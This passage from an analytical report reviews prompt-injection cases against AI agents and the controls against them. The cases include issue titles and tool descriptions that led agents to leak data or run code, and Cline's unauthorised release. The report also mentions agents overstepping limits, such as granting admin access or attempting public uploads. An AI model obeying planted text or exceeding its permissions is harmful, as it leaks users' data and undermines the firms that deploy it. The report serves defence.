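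Storage seems to be a smaller obstacle. In Dai and colleagues' strictest test, the second record took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept every version. It needed only 1.08 times as much. Adapting tools and reviewing logs are probably larger obstacles, as the credit system's retrofit suggests.

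The law can require companies to keep logs and limit how long they may keep them. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, will have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Guda and colleagues note that a 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027. But EU data-protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. A company therefore needs to decide in advance which text an investigator would need and for how long.

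A full log also preserves the planted text, which can mislead the next agent that reads it, as in Tenet's Cloudflare test. AgentTracer and the readers in the other studies are language models, so planted text could mislead them as well. An investigator who uses one should give it only copies of the logs and no tools for changing records or sending data out.

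## What the cases have in common, the harm they did and the controls that fit them

The table compares the main cases. The last row covers a February 2026 incident at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. It did not involve MCP, but it is the clearest case in which planted text probably led to harm outside a test.

| Case | Planted text | Who started the task | Tool used | Effect | Can anyone undo it? | Approval | Test or real |
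| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | Public issue | User | Repository write | Private details published | Not once someone has read them | On by default, test setting unknown | Test |
| Supabase | Support ticket | Developer | Database query | Secret keys copied into a customer's ticket | Only by replacing the keys | Usual in Cursor, test setting unknown | Test |
| Sentry | Fake error report | Developer | Command line | Outside program run | Depends on the program | Varied | Test, partly on machines in real use |
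| Cursor settings | Chat message | Developer | File write | Outside program started | Depends on the program | Not for a new settings file | Test |
| Downloads folder | Instruction file | User | File write and command line | Attempt to install malware | Blocked before it ran | Turned off in the Codex tests | Real file, unknown author |
| WhatsApp | Tool description | User | Messaging | Private chats sent to a stranger | No | Yes, with most of the message off screen | Test |
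| Invoices | Tool description | Analyst | Bank-detail check | Invoice summary sent to an outsider | No | Not for the changed description | Microsoft's scenario |
| Sampling | Server's request | User | File write | Unrequested file saved | Yes, by deleting it | Unknown | Test |
| Cline | Issue title | Outsider who posted the issue | Command line | Unauthorised software release | Partly | None reported | Real |

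In every row, the agent could do something that the person who wrote the planted text could not. A person had started the agent with an ordinary request, such as listing tickets or fixing an error, in every case except Cline's.

The differences between the cases matter more when choosing a control. Inspecting servers could help in the WhatsApp, invoice and sampling cases, where the server was hostile, but not where a genuine server passed on a stranger's words. A company can remove tools that a task doesn't need, but the WhatsApp user needed the tool that sends messages. Restrictions on the user's own computer do little to prevent changes to an account held by another company.

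### An unauthorised release at Cline

Cline publishes the command-line version of its agent on npm. In December 2025, the company set up an automated job to sort new issues on its GitHub repository. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and that each issue went to a Claude-based agent that could run commands. An instruction in an issue's title could therefore lead the agent to run a stranger's code.

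On its own, the sorting job could read the repository and edit issues but couldn't change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with the nightly job that published new versions, so code running in the sorting job could tamper with the publishing job and reach its credentials.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published it on 9 February, and then removed the sorting job within 30 minutes. The company began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0, which installed the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw on users' machines without their asking for it.

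The release is well established. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public advisory, gives the same time and package change as Cline. The link between an issue and the stolen token is less certain. Cline describes how an attacker could have obtained the credentials, but it does not identify the issue responsible or publish the agent's log. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" the sorting job. Khan says he ran his own tests on a copy of the repository. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows an outsider opening and closing a series of test issues on 31 January, while the job was still running and before Khan had published. That fits an attack through the agent, and none of these accounts suggests another route.

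Cline's account does not mention MCP. The agent had direct access to a command line, so a company that avoids MCP can still have this problem.

Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads of the release. This is plausible, because Cline normally gets around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, according to another security company, Socket, quoted in the AI Incident Database. But automated systems also download packages, and one developer may download the same one several times, so the figure doesn't show how many people or machines the release affected.

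StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline took nearly eight hours to publish a corrected version, mark the bad one as deprecated and cancel the token. Users who had installed the bad version had to update Cline and remove OpenClaw themselves. Cline says OpenClaw is not malicious and nobody's data was taken, and it rates the effect on users as low. Whoever held the token could have used it to publish a harmful program instead.

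### What harm to business workflows is documented

The best-documented harm is the staff time spent replacing credentials and checking releases, and almost all the evidence comes from Cline. The company replaced all its publishing credentials, checked every version it had released over eight weeks through four distribution channels, and compared the npm packages file by file with its source code. Cline doesn't say how many hours this took or what it cost.

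Cline withdrew one release and replaced it the same day, and it reports no wider halt to its releases. But it stopped sorting issues automatically, so its staff presumably do more of that work by hand.

None of the public cases shows planted text corrupting a real company's records. The nearest evidence is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Among the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate doesn't apply to ordinary use because the sample included only flagged sessions. Anthropic also doesn't separate actions caused by planted instructions from ordinary errors.

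The WhatsApp message that nobody could take back was sent in a test. Errico and colleagues mention a real leak of email, in which an unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an email delivery service, secretly copied every message to an attacker. The server did this itself, so no agent had to be misled. They also list a bug in the MCP service of Asana, a project-management software company, that exposed customers' data to other customers. Both incidents are documented harm through MCP, but neither was an unintended action by an agent.

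Planted requests also come from established companies. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions. The prompts were among the company's anti-abuse measures, and it says it will stop using them. The report is good evidence that such requests reach agents in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that any agent complied or any customer suffered a loss.

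Nobody has published figures for lost money, delayed orders or business process downtime in the cases in the table. Most of these cases were tests, so there was nothing to count. Companies may also prefer not to report an incident.

### Narrow permissions

A narrow credential limits the data and operations available to an agent, whatever the model outputs. It would have protected the private repositories in the GitHub test, and a database account without access to the table of keys would have protected the keys in the Supabase test. Read-only mode is another way to narrow permissions.

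The NSA recommends applying the same idea to whole groups of tools. An organisation can keep tools for public data, such as weather forecasts, apart from those that reach health or financial records. It can also deny each server access to files and internal networks it doesn't need.

Narrow permissions help less when the task requires the same permission that can be used to cause harm. A WhatsApp assistant needs permission to send messages, and an invoice agent needs permission to read invoices. Cline's sorting job had repository permissions that looked modest, but it was dangerous because it shared storage with another job. A company therefore has to check what a program can reach indirectly as well as what its credential allows.

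Giving each task its own credential mostly adds administrative work. Someone has to decide what access the task needs, create the credential and change it when the task grows. Agents that do this work can also get it wrong. Anthropic reports that when an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A separate automatic check blocked it.

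### Separating agents that read from agents that act

Another approach divides the work between two agents. One reads outside content but has no tools that change anything. The other has those tools but receives only a restricted result from the first, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. To sort support tickets, for example, the reading agent could choose one of three priorities and an ordinary program could store the choice. A planted sentence might still get a ticket the wrong priority, but it could not cause a deletion or a leak.

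Supabase recommends a design of this kind, called CaMeL, to companies that run the whole system themselves, including the model. A privileged model controls the steps, and a quarantined model handles the untrusted data. In the Supabase test, the developer asked only for a list of tickets, so the privileged model would have planned one query, and text in a ticket could not have added another.

Separation would also have suited Cline, whose agent did not need a command line to sort issues. The company says any future automation will be read-only and unable to run commands.

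Separating the agent that reads outside text from the agent that acts is harder when the text is supposed to guide the action, as when a coding agent fixes errors based on error reports. If the reading agent passes on its findings as free text, they can include bad advice. This happened when a coding agent trusted a fix that Sentry's Seer had taken from a fake report. The NSA advises organisations to treat the output of every tool and model as untrusted input to the next step, even if they have already vetted the tool. Separation also does not protect against a poisoned tool description, because the acting agent has to read descriptions to use its tools.

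The main drawback of fixing an agent's plan before it has read anything is lost flexibility. Errico and colleagues point out that people expect an agent to try another approach when it meets an error, and to work out where to find missing information. A fixed plan leaves little room for either.

### Approval prompts and the evidence on fatigue

In principle, an approval prompt could have stopped every case in which someone was present and the prompt showed the important details. It would not have helped at Cline, where the job ran unattended.

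Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people have to confirm too many actions. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and partway through each session replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

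Anthropic was arguing for a feature that removes most prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual. The low stakes could explain why few testers refused, but they don't so easily explain why refusals fell as sessions went on.

Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. In Anthropic's data, 62 per cent of users had bypassed permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Some users do this to save time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that frequent prompts prevent users from starting a large task and walking away.

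People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. They may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous, but they have at least read it. A company could therefore limit approval prompts to a few serious actions, such as adding a server or writing to a new recipient.

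### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, so it is most useful with process-execution tools. In the Sentry and Cursor cases, a strict sandbox might have let the outside program start but kept it away from the developer's credentials. The NSA recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's security features, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot move on to the rest.

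A sandbox does not help if the damage happens in an account on another company's computers. The GitHub and WhatsApp agents used valid connections to such accounts, and no program on the user's machine misbehaved. A sandbox also fails if the agent can switch it off, as it could in the Codex tests. Cline's sorting job ran in a temporary environment that could not change the source code, and the code stayed safe, but that protection did not cover the shared storage.

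Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. An agent that does the same job every night needs little new configuration, but a developer who connects to new services every week needs more and may give up on the sandbox.

### Limits on outgoing connections

The NSA also recommends sending outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy, a program that allows connections only to listed addresses and by permitted methods. A proxy could have stopped Tenet's program from reporting back to the researchers and Claude Code from sending a login token to Forever Security's server. If npm had not been on the list, the coding agents could not have downloaded Tenet's program from there. JavaScript developers need npm packages, though, so their company would have to provide checked internal copies of them.

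In most of the other cases, the data left through a service that the agent was supposed to use. The list of allowed destinations would have included GitHub, WhatsApp and the company that checks bank details. Errico and colleagues argue that network isolation protects little when an agent communicates with several MCP servers, because the agent carries information between them.

An address also doesn't show who can read the data sent there, since GitHub hosts public and private repositories on the same site. Anthropic has made Claude Code check whether a repository is public, private or trusted before sending code there.

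These limits can also catch honest mistakes. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Claude Code's automatic check stopped it, but a list of permitted addresses could also have done so.

### Rules enforced outside the model

A host or gateway can check each tool call before it runs and block any that break a rule. Some rules are fixed, such as Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session, or pinning tool descriptions. A fixed rule gives the same result however persuasive the planted text is. But someone has to foresee each danger, and a rule about repositories doesn't cover WhatsApp messages.

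A company can instead have a separate model judge each call. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Anthropic made it the default for its individual and team plans in August 2026. Its classifier blocks calls that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

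Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in everyday use may be quite different.

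Anthropic's browser-agent results show little about how well auto mode stops prompt injection, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on agents that controlled a browser through MCP tools. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But with the safeguards off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720.

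The effect of an outside check is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the same evaluation tested in Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent of the time with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, so the current rate may differ.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he points to the 11 per cent of commands it missed and asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could catch a malicious program presented as a normal part of the work, the tactic Tenet's fake error reports relied on. He prefers agents that have no access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

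Such a check can also block useful work. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10 per cent of sessions included a blocked call. Anthropic takes this as a sign that auto mode works without slowing legitimate tasks, but it doesn't say how many of the blocks were mistakes. Auto mode may well save time compared with approval prompts. Its users on company plans complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, although this may be because the most active developers adopted it first.

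### Who is said to be responsible

Sentry looks to the companies that make models and agents for protection. This is reasonable because the attacks work only if a model follows the planted text, and the large differences between models suggest that training helps. But these companies can't know which data each customer considers private. Invariant Labs argue that safety training cannot anticipate every organisation's security needs, so the surrounding system must also provide protection.

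That puts more of the responsibility on host makers. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* traces the flaw to how agents handle any outside data, not to Sentry alone. Hosts decide what the user sees, which calls need approval and whether an agent may edit its own settings. Unit 42 attribute their sampling attacks partly to the sampling feature, which they say relies on implicit trust and lacks strong built-in controls, and partly to the design of the editor they tested.

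Some companies fill two of these roles. Anthropic and OpenAI make both the models and the coding agents that run them, so neither can shift responsibility to a separate model maker or agent maker.

Server operators disagree about their own responsibility. Supabase says the weakness comes from how language models use tools and is not specific to MCP, but it accepts a duty to customers who have no security team, writing that "it's up to us to help them deploy as securely as possible". Sentry takes a narrower view of what it can fix. VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* notes that Sentry's MCP server is meant for debugging, which leaves users to decide what their agents may retrieve and run. Alibaba Cloud's case is simpler because the operator sent the prompts itself.

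The NSA quotes MCP's maintainers as saying that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, and it directs most of its recommendations to the organisations that build and run MCP systems. But it also criticises MCP's original design as "flexible and underspecified" and calls for clearer specifications. The agency believes no single patch can fix these risks, because they extend from the protocol's design to the monitoring of agents in use.

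The deploying firm chooses the agent's task, tools and credentials. Cline accepts this and compares its own setup to giving every GitHub user access to a command line. It had also left Khan's warning unanswered for more than five weeks. The AI Incident Database entry does not assign fault, but it lists Anthropic among the alleged developers of the system involved, and Cline as both its deployer and one of those harmed.

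However, a firm may not know what it has deployed. Errico and colleagues observe that MCP lets employees connect an agent to several systems without an engineer reviewing the combination. It is fair to blame the firm for that combination only if the firm had a practical way to control it. An administrator can keep an agent away from data it doesn't need only if the server offers a credential narrow enough to exclude that data.
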